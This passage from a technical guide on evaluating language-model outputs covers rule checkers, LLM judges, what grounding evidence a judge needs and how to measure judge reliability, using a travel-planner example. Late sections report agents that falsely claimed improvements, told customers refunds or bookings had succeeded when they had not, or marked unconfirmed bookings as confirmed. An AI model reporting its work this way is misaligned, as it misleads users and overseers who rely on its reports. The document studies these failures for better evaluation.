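The design allows both "hard" critics, which test correctness, and "soft" critics, which assess style and preferences. A language model may serve as a soft critic but not as a hard one, because the system's guarantee depends on the hard critics.

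Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, tested the design on 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a public benchmark. A plan passes only if it meets every hard constraint, such as the budget, and every commonsense constraint, such as not repeating restaurants. Later that year, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested newer models on the same number of requests in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*. The first two rows below come from the earlier study and the others from the later one.

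| Model | Plans that pass, without critics | Plans that pass, with critics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

The critics helped every model, but they were the benchmark's own scoring code, which a deployed system would not have. The experiments therefore measured how often a model could find a passing plan within ten rounds when its critics checked every requirement of the test, and usually it could not. In the GPT-4-Turbo experiment, every request still ended with a plan, but about four in five of those plans failed, and a travel planner for real customers would have to withhold them.

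Part of the difficulty came from the options the model was given. A hotel with a seven-night minimum cannot suit a five-day stay, yet it remained in the prompt round after round. When the later study removed such hotels after their first rejection, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed.

*TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2025) applies rules even earlier, discarding unsuitable options before planning begins. It then settles the order of the cities and the days in each, and adds hotels and meals, checking every step. Later steps are not allowed to undo a requirement that the plan already meets, and up to eight rounds of repair follow. With GPT-4o, 91.1% of its plans for 180 TravelPlanner requests passed, compared with 23.9% for LLM-Modulo with the same model. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one change, but its size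 suggests that rules help more during planning than after it. The paper also lists an approach based on formal verification at 93.3%, but that approach took an average of 245.7 seconds per request, compared with 22.6 for TriFlow.

A more recent system, described in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026), gained less. It also used GPT-4o, and a rule-based evaluator scored each plan and suggested improvements. The system passed 52% of the time with the evaluator and 30% without it. These figures are rough, since the paper reports a pass rate for the same unrevised planner of 25% in one comparison and 20% in another.

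Current models produce better plans to begin with, but they fail most often on the requirements that are hardest to write rules for. Qi and colleagues tested 15 models in 2026. The best, GPT-5.6, produced a fully sound plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, and the median model did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 failed to meet the traveller's unstated needs in 53.7% of the tasks that had any. Its next most common failure, leaving too little time to travel between places, affected 13.3%.

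### What a sound checker guarantees

A checker is sound if it never passes an output that breaks its requirement. If every checker is sound and the system releases a plan only when all of them approve it, every released plan meets every listed requirement, however unreliable the language model is. A poor model lowers the number of plans the system releases.

The guarantee covers only the requirements someone has written down. The Lisbon plan could pass sound checks for dates, budget and lift and still send the traveller up a steep hill. The guarantee also depends on accurate records. If the hotel closed its lift yesterday and the records don't show it, the check won't detect the closure. Any step that converts the plan into a form code can read must be accurate too. If a language model does the conversion and leaves out a hotel night, the budget check will approve an understated total.

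Rule checks can also be wrong in the same way every time. Qi and colleagues once had 19 hand-written rules about which kinds of traveller could not appear in the same request. They withdrew the rules after an audit found that, for every pair the rules barred, thousands of hotels and other records suited both kinds of traveller, and that several rules encoded stereotypes about age or disability. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, describe a simpler mistake in their evaluation of a Chinese business-analysis agent. One rule searched conversations for the Chinese word for "human", but 87% of its matches came from the word for "artificial intelligence", which contains it.

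Even accurate rules may catch only the faults their writers thought of. Ren and Ahn compared their rules for failed runs with what a language model found in the same conversations. Every failure the rules reported was real, but they found only a third of the failures. Ren and Ahn use this gap to decide what a language model has to check.

Language models can help extend the list of rules. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the code for several of the travel critics, including the budget check, and found that the code needed only small corrections. A person can review such code once, whereas a model used as a judge may be inconsistent from one plan to the next.

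Users' comments can also reveal missing requirements, but they are easy to misread. A traveller who writes "somewhere livelier, please" may mean the hotel, the district or the whole city. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, treat any requirement inferred from a comment as a guess. Their method produces several options that satisfy the guess and adopts the guess only if the user's replies never contradict it. In a film-recommendation test with at most 20 suggestions, the method found a suitable film 73% of the time, compared with 42% for the best prompting method. Few travellers would comment on 20 itineraries, so the method would suit a planner that learns over many trips better than one that handles a single booking.

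### Writing criteria for a judge

Some requirements can't be checked reliably by a rule, so a judge has to assess them. In the review *When AIs Judge AIs*, Yu (2025) describes three common forms of judging: scoring one output, comparing two, and working through a checklist.

For the traveller who cannot manage steep climbs, a designer could ask a judge to rate from 1 to 5 how well the plan suits them. Three of the four days suit them well, so the judge might reasonably give it a 4. If the designer instead asks whether any walk in the plan includes a steep climb, the answer is yes, regardless of the other three days.

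Ren and Ahn compared the two approaches by having Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same 259 replies. In one version, the judge answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it addressed the task and whether it reached a conclusion, and a fixed formula turned the answers into a score. In the other, the judge gave a score from 1 to 5. Differences between the replies accounted for 86% of the variation in the checklist scores and 81% in the direct scores. The rest came from disagreement between the judges.

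The difference was larger for whole conversations. The two judge models either labelled a conversation's outcome directly or recorded specific events, such as the user repeating a request, from which a rule derived the label. Their agreement was 0.63 for direct labels and 0.81 for derived ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checklist of events made the judges more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, since two models from the same company may share mistakes.

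A yes-or-no question can still be vague. The two models' answers agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply reached a conclusion (0.93) but hardly at all on whether it claimed too much (0.21), a fault Opus flagged in 53 replies and Sonnet in 15. Ren and Ahn drop any question with agreement below 0.60 until someone has rewritten it, and other designers could easily do the same.

Graded scales are useful for qualities that come in degrees, such as warmth of tone, and for ranking several acceptable plans. Each grade should describe something a reader can observe. Comparing two plans can also help with ranking, because the judge doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. But a comparison doesn't show whether either plan should be released. If one plan costs €1,260 and another €1,300, the judge may pick the better one even though both are over the traveller's budget.

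Comparing answers can also help find criteria. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of answers to the same request, one of which people preferred. A language model lists each answer's strengths and faults, and must quote the relevant instruction and the passage that follows or breaks it. It then writes a short list of criteria that explains the preference. The researchers keep the list only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer. They trained a model on 3,000 examples to write such lists. With its criteria, an 8-billion-parameter judge with no extra training averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for an earlier criteria-based judge four times its size. For the travel planner, each pair could be an old plan that travellers accepted and a similar one that drew complaints.

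The same paper found that long lists of criteria contain a lot of repetition. Most examples in an existing collection had at least seven criteria. When the researchers deleted a few at random and retrained the judge, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. This is a good reason to remove overlapping criteria, but it doesn't show that an evaluator can do without the rest. Choosing the better of two answers may take only one clear difference, but a release check may have only one criterion that catches a particular fault.

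Requiring quotations is also worth copying. A judge that reports a steep climb should quote the traveller's words and the line about the walk to the castle. Ordinary code can then check that both passages exist, so that a judge can't object to something the plan does not contain.

The judge also needs a "cannot tell" verdict. If the plan mentions a walk but gives no route, either "yes" or "no" would be a guess. Ren and Ahn's system does not review a conversation when too little of the evidence is available. It also has a separate label for conversations that end after one exchange with no sign of success or failure. Of the 107 conversations they examined, 46 received that label, and a system without it would have had to count them as successes or failures. In the travel planner, "cannot tell" should never count as a pass, and should trigger a search for the missing information or a question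 to the traveller.

### Writing the checks along with the plan

A fixed list of checks works when tasks are similar. For more varied work, *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a strong model plans the subtasks and writes checks for each one. It writes Python code for requirements that code can test, and plain language for those that need a judge. A cheaper model carries out the subtasks. If a subtask fails any check, the cheaper model tries again with the error message or the judge's explanation. After three failed attempts, the strong model writes a new plan.

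For the Lisbon trip, the planning model might hand over the subtask "book a hotel" with checks for three nights, a lift and a price of at most €220 a night. These checks are set before anyone has chosen a hotel, so they can't be adjusted to fit one. But they come from the same reading of the request as the plan. If the planning model wrongly counts two nights, its check will also require two, so the travel planner should keep its own rule for counting nights.

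Xu and colleagues compared these checks with a general verifier, an agent that had the same tools but received only the subtask's instructions and the result. The error columns below appear to show errors as a share of all tasks.

| Test, with the general verifier / the planner's checks | Accuracy | Wrong work passed | Correct work failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming tasks | 28.4% / 40.5% | 71.6% / 23.0% | 0% / 21.6% |
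| Olympiad mathematics | 29.0% / 41.2% | 65.4% / 55.4% | 1.4% / 1.0% |
| Questions about news articles | 77.6% / 78.2% | 18.8% / 21.2% | 14.2% / 4.8% |

On the programming tasks, the general verifier seems to have approved every program, since its accuracy and its share of wrong work passed add up to 100%. The planner's checks caught most of the faulty programs but also rejected about half of the correct ones.

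One of the mathematics problems shows what a specific check can add. It asks for a value of $x$ that never solves the following equation, whatever the value of $a$:

$$(1+a)x^4+x^3-(3a+2)x^2-4a=0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $a$ gives

$$(x^4+x^3-2x^2)+a(x^4-3x^2-4)=0$$

The bracket after $a$ is zero when $x$ is 2 or −2, so $a$ has no effect at those values, and the model gave both as answers. But the other bracket is also zero at −2, so −2 solves the equation for every $a$, and only 2 is correct. The general verifier accepted both answers, but a Python check written by the planner caught the error.

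The approach helped least with questions about news articles, where nearly all the checks were in plain language. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it scored 64.6% on these questions, below the general verifier's 79.0%. Most of the benefit seems to come from checks that code can run.

### Combining the results

Once the checks have run, the evaluator can combine their results into a decision with a weighted score. *KnowU-Bench*, for example, gives the rule checks a weight of $\lambda$ and the judge $1-\lambda$, and sets $\lambda$ separately for each task. It is 1 when code can check everything and 0 when only a judge can. Between those extremes, it falls as more of the requirements depend on the user's preferences. On 26 sample tasks, the weighted score came closer to the ratings of four human experts than the rule checks alone did.

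Such a score can even rank a plan with a fatal defect above a sound one. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the evaluator has two plans for Lisbon:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, with a limit of €1,200 | €1,260 | €1,155 |
| Rule checks passed | 4 of 5 (0.80) | 5 of 5 (1.00) |
| Judge's score | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Weighted score | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Pass-or-fail gate on the budget | Fail | Pass |

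Plan A scores higher because it is a more attractive trip, although the travellers cannot afford it. A rule that releases any plan scoring above 0.80 would let it through. A gate would stop it, because a gate rejects any plan that fails the budget check, whatever its score.

*KnowU-Bench* counts a task as a success only if the score is above 0.99. On the harder personalised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average score of 0.75 but succeeded in only 20.9% of cases. Most of its work was nearly right, but an error such as sending lunch to the wrong address would still matter to the user.

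Some designers add a minimum for each part of the score. Nimasha and colleagues give budget 30% of the total, use of time 25%, sensible routes 20%, variety 15% and other constraints 10%. A plan must score at least 75 out of 100 overall and at least 60 on every part. A plan that scored 0 on other constraints and 100 on everything else would total 90, so only the minimum of 60 on each part would prevent its release.

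Even this can let an unaffordable plan through. In their scheme, a plan that exactly matches the budget gets 90 points for cost, and one that exceeds it by more than 30% gets none. If the score fell linearly between the two, the €1,260 plan, which is 5% over budget, would get 75 points and pass. A limit that the traveller cannot exceed needs a yes-or-no check, and only plans that pass it should get a graded score.

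Qi and colleagues calculate their overall benchmark score as a geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of four category scores. One weak category lowers this more than it lowers an ordinary average. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, the average is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.56. But 0.56 is still well above zero, so they also report the share of tasks that pass every check. GPT-5.6's ordinary average across the four categories would be 82%, although fewer than half of its plans for solvable tasks were fully sound.

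Gates have a cost of their own, because false alarms add up. Suppose a judge applies ten criteria, each of which wrongly fails 3% of sound plans, and the errors are independent. The share of sound plans that pass all ten is

$$0.97^{10}\approx 0.74$$

The evaluator would block about a quarter of the sound plans. VeriMAP rejected many correct programs, which is consistent with this, since it ran about 17 checks on average on each hard programming task and required all of them to pass.

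The travel planner could reasonably use gates for defects that would ruin the trip, such as an impossible connection, a total over the limit or a walk that the traveller cannot manage. The tone and the variety of the sights can go into a score that ranks the remaining plans. The evaluator should also keep the separate results, because a developer can't tell from a single figure which part got worse. Ren and Ahn go further and report each part of their evaluation side by side, with no weighted total.

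### When a judge needs tools

A judge can be a single call to a language model, or an agent that takes several steps before it decides, which researchers call "agent-as-a-judge". Such an agent might open files, run a program or search a database, and then give a verdict on each requirement.

The best-known result in favour of an evaluator agent comes from a test on 55 software-development tasks. According to Yu, the agent disagreed with the majority of human judges in 0.3% of cases, compared with 31% for a single language model acting as judge. But the single model saw only the final output, while the agent could also examine the steps that led to it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the agent's tools from that of the extra evidence.

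An agent that has tools may still use them badly. The general verifier in Xu and colleagues' experiment could run code and tests, but it seems to have approved every program. Tools may also leave the language model's biases in place.

Ordinary code can often fetch what the judge needs. If every plan requires the hotel's record and the gradient of each walk, the system can look them up and include them in a single call. An agent is more useful when one finding determines what to look for next. For example, if the plan relies on a tram to avoid the climb to the castle, the evaluator has to find out whether the tram runs that Friday. If it doesn't, the evaluator must look for a bus or a flatter route before it can decide whether the outing is possible.

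A team can work out the cost from a sample of plans. Suppose a single call costs €0.01 per plan and an agent costs €0.20, and the agent catches ten more faulty plans in every thousand. The agent then adds €190 per thousand plans, or €19 for each extra faulty plan it catches. That is worth paying to prevent a missed flight, but not to correct a clumsy sentence. Ren and Ahn keep such costs down by running the rules first. Their system then calls a small model for the cases that the rules leave uncertain, and a panel of models from different developers only for those still unresolved.

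## What the evaluator must be shown

A judge that works in a single call, without tools to look up missing facts, depends on what the system sends it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of evidence that such a judge often lacks. One is the current state of something outside the text, such as a database record or a file that an agent has changed. The other is a fact that neither the text nor the judge's training supplies, such as the latest recommended dose of a medicine. Without that evidence, the judge can assess only how plausible the output looks.

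### Why a judge misses conflicts with material it has not read

In the RAGTruth example about adding a second storey to a house, the system wrongly replied that the cost could not be determined from its passages, although one of them gave a range. The same reply would be correct if the passages had no information about cost. A judge that receives only the reply has no basis for giving different verdicts in the two cases.

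Kumar and colleagues state this as a condition. Let $w$ be the grounding material, $y$ the output, $a(y,w)$ whether the output is acceptable given that material, and $h(w)$ the part of the material that reaches the judge. The judge receives enough if, for every output $y$ and any two sets of material $w$ and $w'$,

$$h(w)=h(w')\;\Rightarrow\;a(y,w)=a(y,w')$$

The evaluator must be shown enough to distinguish any two situations that call for different verdicts. A more capable model can't make up for missing input. It may know what a second storey usually costs, but it can't know what the passages said unless it is shown them. The designer can still leave out the many details that don't affect any verdict. To judge the Lisbon plan, for example, an evaluator needs the hotel's room rate but not the year the hotel was built.

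The idea builds on Ashby's work on "error-controlled" regulators, which sense only the error. A thermostat, for example, responds to a cold draught only after the room has begun to cool. The steadier such a regulator keeps the temperature, the less information it can get from the temperature about the draught. A "cause-controlled" regulator senses the disturbance itself, as a heating system does when it measures the temperature outdoors. Conant and Ashby wrote in 1970 that this kind of regulation "may, in principle, be made perfect". For a judge, the grounding material serves the same purpose as the outdoor sensor.

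The argument explains why some errors are undetectable, but it does not predict well how much a particular judge will gain from the source. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before the relevant experiments and tested 81. Results went in the predicted direction for 50 of them, but only 32 met the numerical target. Every attempt to use the theory's measures of information to predict results for individual items failed or showed no effect.

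### Judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues had each judge assess the same outputs twice under the same instructions, once with the source material and once without it. The outputs came from public datasets in which the errors were already marked. One test used 300 answers from RAGTruth, 50 of them free of errors. The table gives each judge's F1 score, which is high only if the judge marks most of the faulty text and little else.

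| Judge | Without the passages | With the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored lower without the passages than Gemini did with them. Opus also gained the most from the passages, so a stronger judge is still worth having when they are provided.

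A second test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection that pairs claims with documents. The measure was balanced accuracy, which combines the detection rate $D$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{D+(1-F)}{2}$$

Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

Showing the judge the source can help mainly by preventing false alarms. On sentences from news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was $(0.93+0.20)/2\approx0.57$. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the sound ones, and its balanced accuracy was 0.77. A travel planner with a judge that lacks the source might therefore receive many complaints about good hotels. Acting on such complaints can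 do damage, as Kumar and colleagues found when they sent a judge's reports back to the generator.

Checking an answer for internal contradictions did not make up for withholding the source passages. Adding this check to the judge without passages reduced the share of marked errors it found from 65% to 30%. The answers were usually internally consistent and contradicted only the passages.

Figures for errors found in RAGTruth need some caution, because a program decided whether each complaint pointed at a marked error. With a lenient matching method, the share of errors found rose from 65% without the passages to 91% with them. With a stricter method, which looked for overlap with the quoted text, it fell from 95% to 92%. The F1 scores and the LLM-AggreFact results don't depend on either method.

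Showing the judge the source text does not always help. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On translations from English, it lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the source text led the judge to focus on whether the meaning had carried over. Many translation errors, such as bad grammar, are visible in the translation itself.

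### Reference answers, irrelevant documents and extracts

Developers often already have a correct answer and may want to give it to the judge instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, and on questions with a single correct answer. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Added to the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
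|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| A reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

An accurate summary may include a fact that the reference summary leaves out, and the judge then reports that fact as unsupported. Even when the judge had the article, adding the reference raised the false-alarm rate from 31% to 70%, so the judge seems to have relied on the reference. This is another reason not to compare the travel planner's plan with a stored itinerary. A reference is sufficient when only one answer is correct, so a stored value is fine for something like the number of nights.

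Seeing the question can also mislead a judge that has no source. On the single-answer questions, the judge scored 0.645 when it saw the question and 0.790 when it didn't. The researchers suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject others, but the two sets of instructions also differed in wording.

Irrelevant documents do more harm when they replace the right ones than when they are added to them. On RAGTruth, the judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the right passages, 12.4 with no passages and 20.9 with passages from a different question. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right passages only reduced the share of errors found from 92% to 87%. Ten extra hotel records would probably do the travel planner's judge little harm, but giving it the record of a similarly named hotel instead of the right one could produce a series of false complaints.

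The judge also needs much less than the full source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when given the full source. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. In another version, they kept the full source, numbered its sentences and required the judge to cite one for each defect. This cut false complaints to 2.88 and lowered the share of errors found by half a percentage point.

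These extracts kept the original wording, and rewriting the evidence works less well. When the judge restated the source before assessing summaries of long documents, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although most of the restatements were faithful. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, found a similar loss when judges compared pairs of answers. One call to the model recorded the evidence in both answers, and a second call chose between them from that record alone. Compared with a single call that listed the evidence with the answers still in view, agreement with human preferences was 4.3 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6 points lower for GPT-5. The two setups also differed in other ways, including the number of calls, so the missing originals may not explain the whole loss. Singh recommends keeping such records for later review while still giving the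 judge the original answers.

### A checker without a language model

Kumar and colleagues also built a checker around a small entailment model, which detects only whether one statement follows from another. The model found 64% of the errors in RAGTruth when it was used on pairs of statements. The researchers then organised its results into a graph that links each claim to the source sentences that support or contradict it, and to the requirements it should meet. The checker looks for patterns in the graph, such as a claim with no support, and reports the evidence for each defect.

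On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the errors and made 5.6 false complaints per error-free answer. A language-model judge with the same source found 91.5% and made 7.5 false complaints. But on the summaries mentioned earlier, the graph flagged nearly everything because it treated paraphrases as unsupported, and its balanced accuracy was 0.522, close to guessing. On LLM-AggreFact, the graph scored 0.621, well below the judges that had the documents. In the travel planner, it might be suitable for checking a cancellation policy that the plan copies almost word for word, but it would be a poor choice for a chatty description of the hotel.

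### When the evidence comes from the generator

In longer tasks, the judge often reads the agent's own record of its work. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what happens when that record does not contain the result that matters. An agent repeatedly edited a website's sign-up pages to increase sign-ups. A separate program, which the agent could not access, simulated visitors and calculated their chance of signing up from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, the page size, the number of steps and the length of the text.

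Each change was kept or rejected under one of three arrangements. The first accepted the agent's own report. The second used a stronger model as a judge, which read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. The judge was instructed to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. The third kept a change only if the simulated count rose. Each arrangement had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The count started at about 33.

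| Basis for keeping a change | Kept changes that brought no gain | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 56% | 76.7 |
| The judge's reading of the files and changes | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulated count | 0%, by definition | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought no measured gain. In one run that relied on the agent's reports, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and the next three reduced them to 91.

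The judge made errors in both directions. The reported rates imply that it accepted nine of its 18 changes, and that four of those nine reduced sign-ups. They also imply that it rejected three of the eight changes that increased sign-ups. It approved a new banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. The judge had to predict how the visitors would react, while the third arrangement counted them.

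Park and Choi then gave the agents a control task in which the files contained all the evidence needed to judge the work. The site had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge now made no errors. Relying on the agent's own report still failed, because half of the changes accepted that way achieved nothing. A judge that reads only the agent's work can therefore be enough when the work shows whether it meets the requirements.

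This was a small pilot study with one agent model, one judge model and one main task. The size of the gap depends on the formula that Park and Choi chose for their simulated visitors, and they claim only that a gap exists. The number of sign-ups was also an imperfect measure of success. When the agent removed the email verification step, sign-ups rose by seven, but the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, and many website owners would reject it for the same reason.

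Judges can also overlook evidence that is in the record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that told customers a refund or booking change had gone through when the database showed otherwise. Such claims accounted for 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks. Five judge models read the conversations, including the results of the agents' tool calls. Even with the full task specification, no judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one more than 65% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as proof. They were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but a database query would show whether the change had been made without needing a judge.

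*OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop programs, compared the two approaches on 120 tasks. Code that read the program's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of them, while a judge that read the agent's steps and screenshots agreed on 95. A screenshot may not show, for example, that the agent typed two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) found that two separate judges, one reading the agent's record and one inspecting the resulting state, together caught the most problems. A single judge with access to both gathered less evidence than the state-only judge and missed more problems.

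### Routing the evidence in the travel planner

To list the grounding material, the designer can ask, for each check, what could change in the world without changing the plan's text. If the Lisbon hotel raised its rate from €205 to €230 a night, the plan would still show a total of €1,155, but the trip would cost €1,230, so the evaluator needs the current rate. Repeating this for the other checks produces a list of facts, and the system needs a way to give each one to the evaluator.

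The designer then checks where each fact was recorded. The evaluator can treat a database's reply to a query as evidence, but the language model's summary of that reply is a claim it needs to check. It can use the generator's account to find a record, but it should read the record itself.

| Fact to check | What the evaluator reads itself | What it may take from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, budget and wishes | The traveller's original message | Nothing, since a paraphrase may omit a wish |
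| Fares, room rate and lift | The flight and hotel database | Flight numbers and the hotel's identifier |
| Total cost | Recorded prices and the log of the calculator's inputs | The stated total, to compare with a fresh calculation |
| Steepness of Friday's walk | Map data | The start, the end and the planned route |
| "No cheaper hotel has a lift" | The results of a new search | The search terms, after checking them against the request |
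| The reason for choosing a hotel | Nothing, unless the reason states a fact | The explanation, which cannot make a failed plan pass |

If the planner also makes bookings, the evaluator must look them up with the airline or hotel, because a record that the planner can edit is not independent evidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a booking as confirmed without capturing the page that would have shown the confirmation, then added both flights to the user's calendar as confirmed. An evaluator that checked the calendar would have found only the agent's own claim.

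To check a claim that something does not exist, the evaluator needs a record of the search. One fault described in *GroundEval* (2026), a test of agents that use company records, is reporting that no review of an incident exists without searching where such reviews are stored. A search can also be incomplete. *No Trace, No Claim* (2026) describes an agent that reported 100 matching accounts because a database had returned 100 rows, although the database held more. The travel planner's database should therefore report how many hotels matched the search as well as how many it returned.

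Each record also needs a timestamp. If a fare was €270 when the language model wrote the plan and is €310 now, the evaluator needs the current fare to decide whether to release the plan, and the earlier fare to work out whether the language model misread the price or the price went up. If the database keeps only the latest value, the evaluator can't tell which happened.

The code that fetches these records for the judge should select the relevant entries, keep their original wording and number them, so that the judge can cite an entry for each defect. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must adapt to changing business rules, already checks its judge's quotations with code, which rejects a finding if the quoted passage is not in the agent's files.

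A developer can test these routes with a copy of the database. The developer takes a plan that passes, removes the lift from the hotel's record in the copy, and runs the evaluator again on the same plan. If the plan still passes, either the record is not reaching the evaluator or the evaluator is not using it.

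## Testing the evaluator against human judgement

Removing the lift from a hotel's record shows whether one fact reaches the evaluator, but not how often its verdicts on ordinary plans are right. To find that out, developers have to get people to judge some of the same plans, then count the plans on which the verdicts differ.

### Collecting the labels

For the judge in the travel planner, the procedure has six steps:

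1. Draw a random sample of real plans from the point where the judge will work. If rule checks run first, sample only from plans that passed them.
2. Ask at least two people to mark each plan as sound or faulty and to name any defect. They should see the same grounding material as the judge, but not its verdict.
3. Measure how often the people agree, discuss the disagreements, clarify the instructions and settle on one label per plan.
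4. Set some labelled plans aside, and use only the others while choosing the judge's model and wording its instructions.
5. Run the finished judge on the plans set aside, and calculate its error rates from those alone.
6. Test again whenever the judge's model, instructions or evidence changes, or the generator does.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practice guide, also recommends pass-or-fail labels and a final test on labels not used for tuning. Producing the labels takes the most work. The 2,458 labels in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took about 500 hours of skilled work, or roughly 12 minutes each, with two groups labelling everything independently.

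### The rates in an example of 100 plans

Suppose people mark 20 of 100 plans as faulty. The judge flags 14 of those and 8 of the 80 sound ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The detection rate $D$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ are then

$$D=\frac{14}{20}=70\%\qquad F=\frac{8}{80}=10\%$$

Report precision is the share of the judge's complaints that identify a real defect. If each flagged plan has one complaint, and every complaint about a faulty plan names the right fault, precision is 14/22, or about 64%. But a judge can flag a faulty plan for the wrong reason. It might flag the Lisbon plan with the missing hotel night by wrongly reporting that the hotel has no lift. The plan would count as detected even though the complaint is false, so the people should name the defect in each faulty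 plan.

The judge and the people agree on 86 of the 100 plans. That sounds good until one considers a judge that never flags anything, which would agree with them on the 80 sound plans. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if both sides kept their own rates of flagging but picked plans independently. The people mark 20% of plans as faulty and the judge flags 22%, so

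$$p_e=0.20\times0.22+0.80\times0.78=0.668$$

$$\kappa=\frac{0.86-0.668}{1-0.668}\approx0.58$$

For the judge that never flags anything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.80, and kappa is 0.

The same raw agreement can produce quite different kappas. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, a judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, almost the same as in the travel example, but kappa was 0.71. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 54%, compared with 67% for the travel plans.

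Kappa also doesn't show which way a judge errs. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, tested two judges against a person's labels. DeepSeek agreed with the person on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. When they disagreed with the person, DeepSeek tended to reject answers the person had accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers the person had rejected. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the tested models' scores by 4 to 15 points.

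Precision depends on how common faults are. If a better generator produced only 50 faulty plans in 1,000, the same judge would flag 35 of them, along with 95 of the 950 sound plans. Its precision would fall to 27%, although its error rates had not changed. Most of the plans it sent back for revision would be sound, and revision can make them worse.

### How many plans to label

The judge found 14 of 20 faulty plans, but it might have found 11 or 17 of another 20. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%. The judge might miss half of all faults or only one in seven. The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows:

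| Faulty plans in the sample | Interval if the judge flags 70% | Plans to label if 20% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% to 85% | 100 |
| 50 | 56% to 81% | 250 |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | 500 |
| 200 | 63% to 76% | 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate is estimated from 80 sound plans, so its interval is narrower, at 5% to 19%. Kappa is uncertain too. *Asking Back* (2026) validated a judge on a 200-item set and reported a kappa of 0.84 for one set of criteria, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.94.

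If only 5% of plans are faulty, a random sample needs about 2,000 plans to include 100 faulty ones. Developers can reduce the labelling by sampling doubtful cases more heavily. *Damage Predicts Recovery* ran two judges on 3,000 answers, and a person labelled all 252 on which the judges disagreed and 252 of those on which they agreed. The study then weighted the two groups by their true frequency, because disputed answers were overrepresented in the labelled sample. Developers can also plant faults in sound plans, but these may be easier to catch than real ones.

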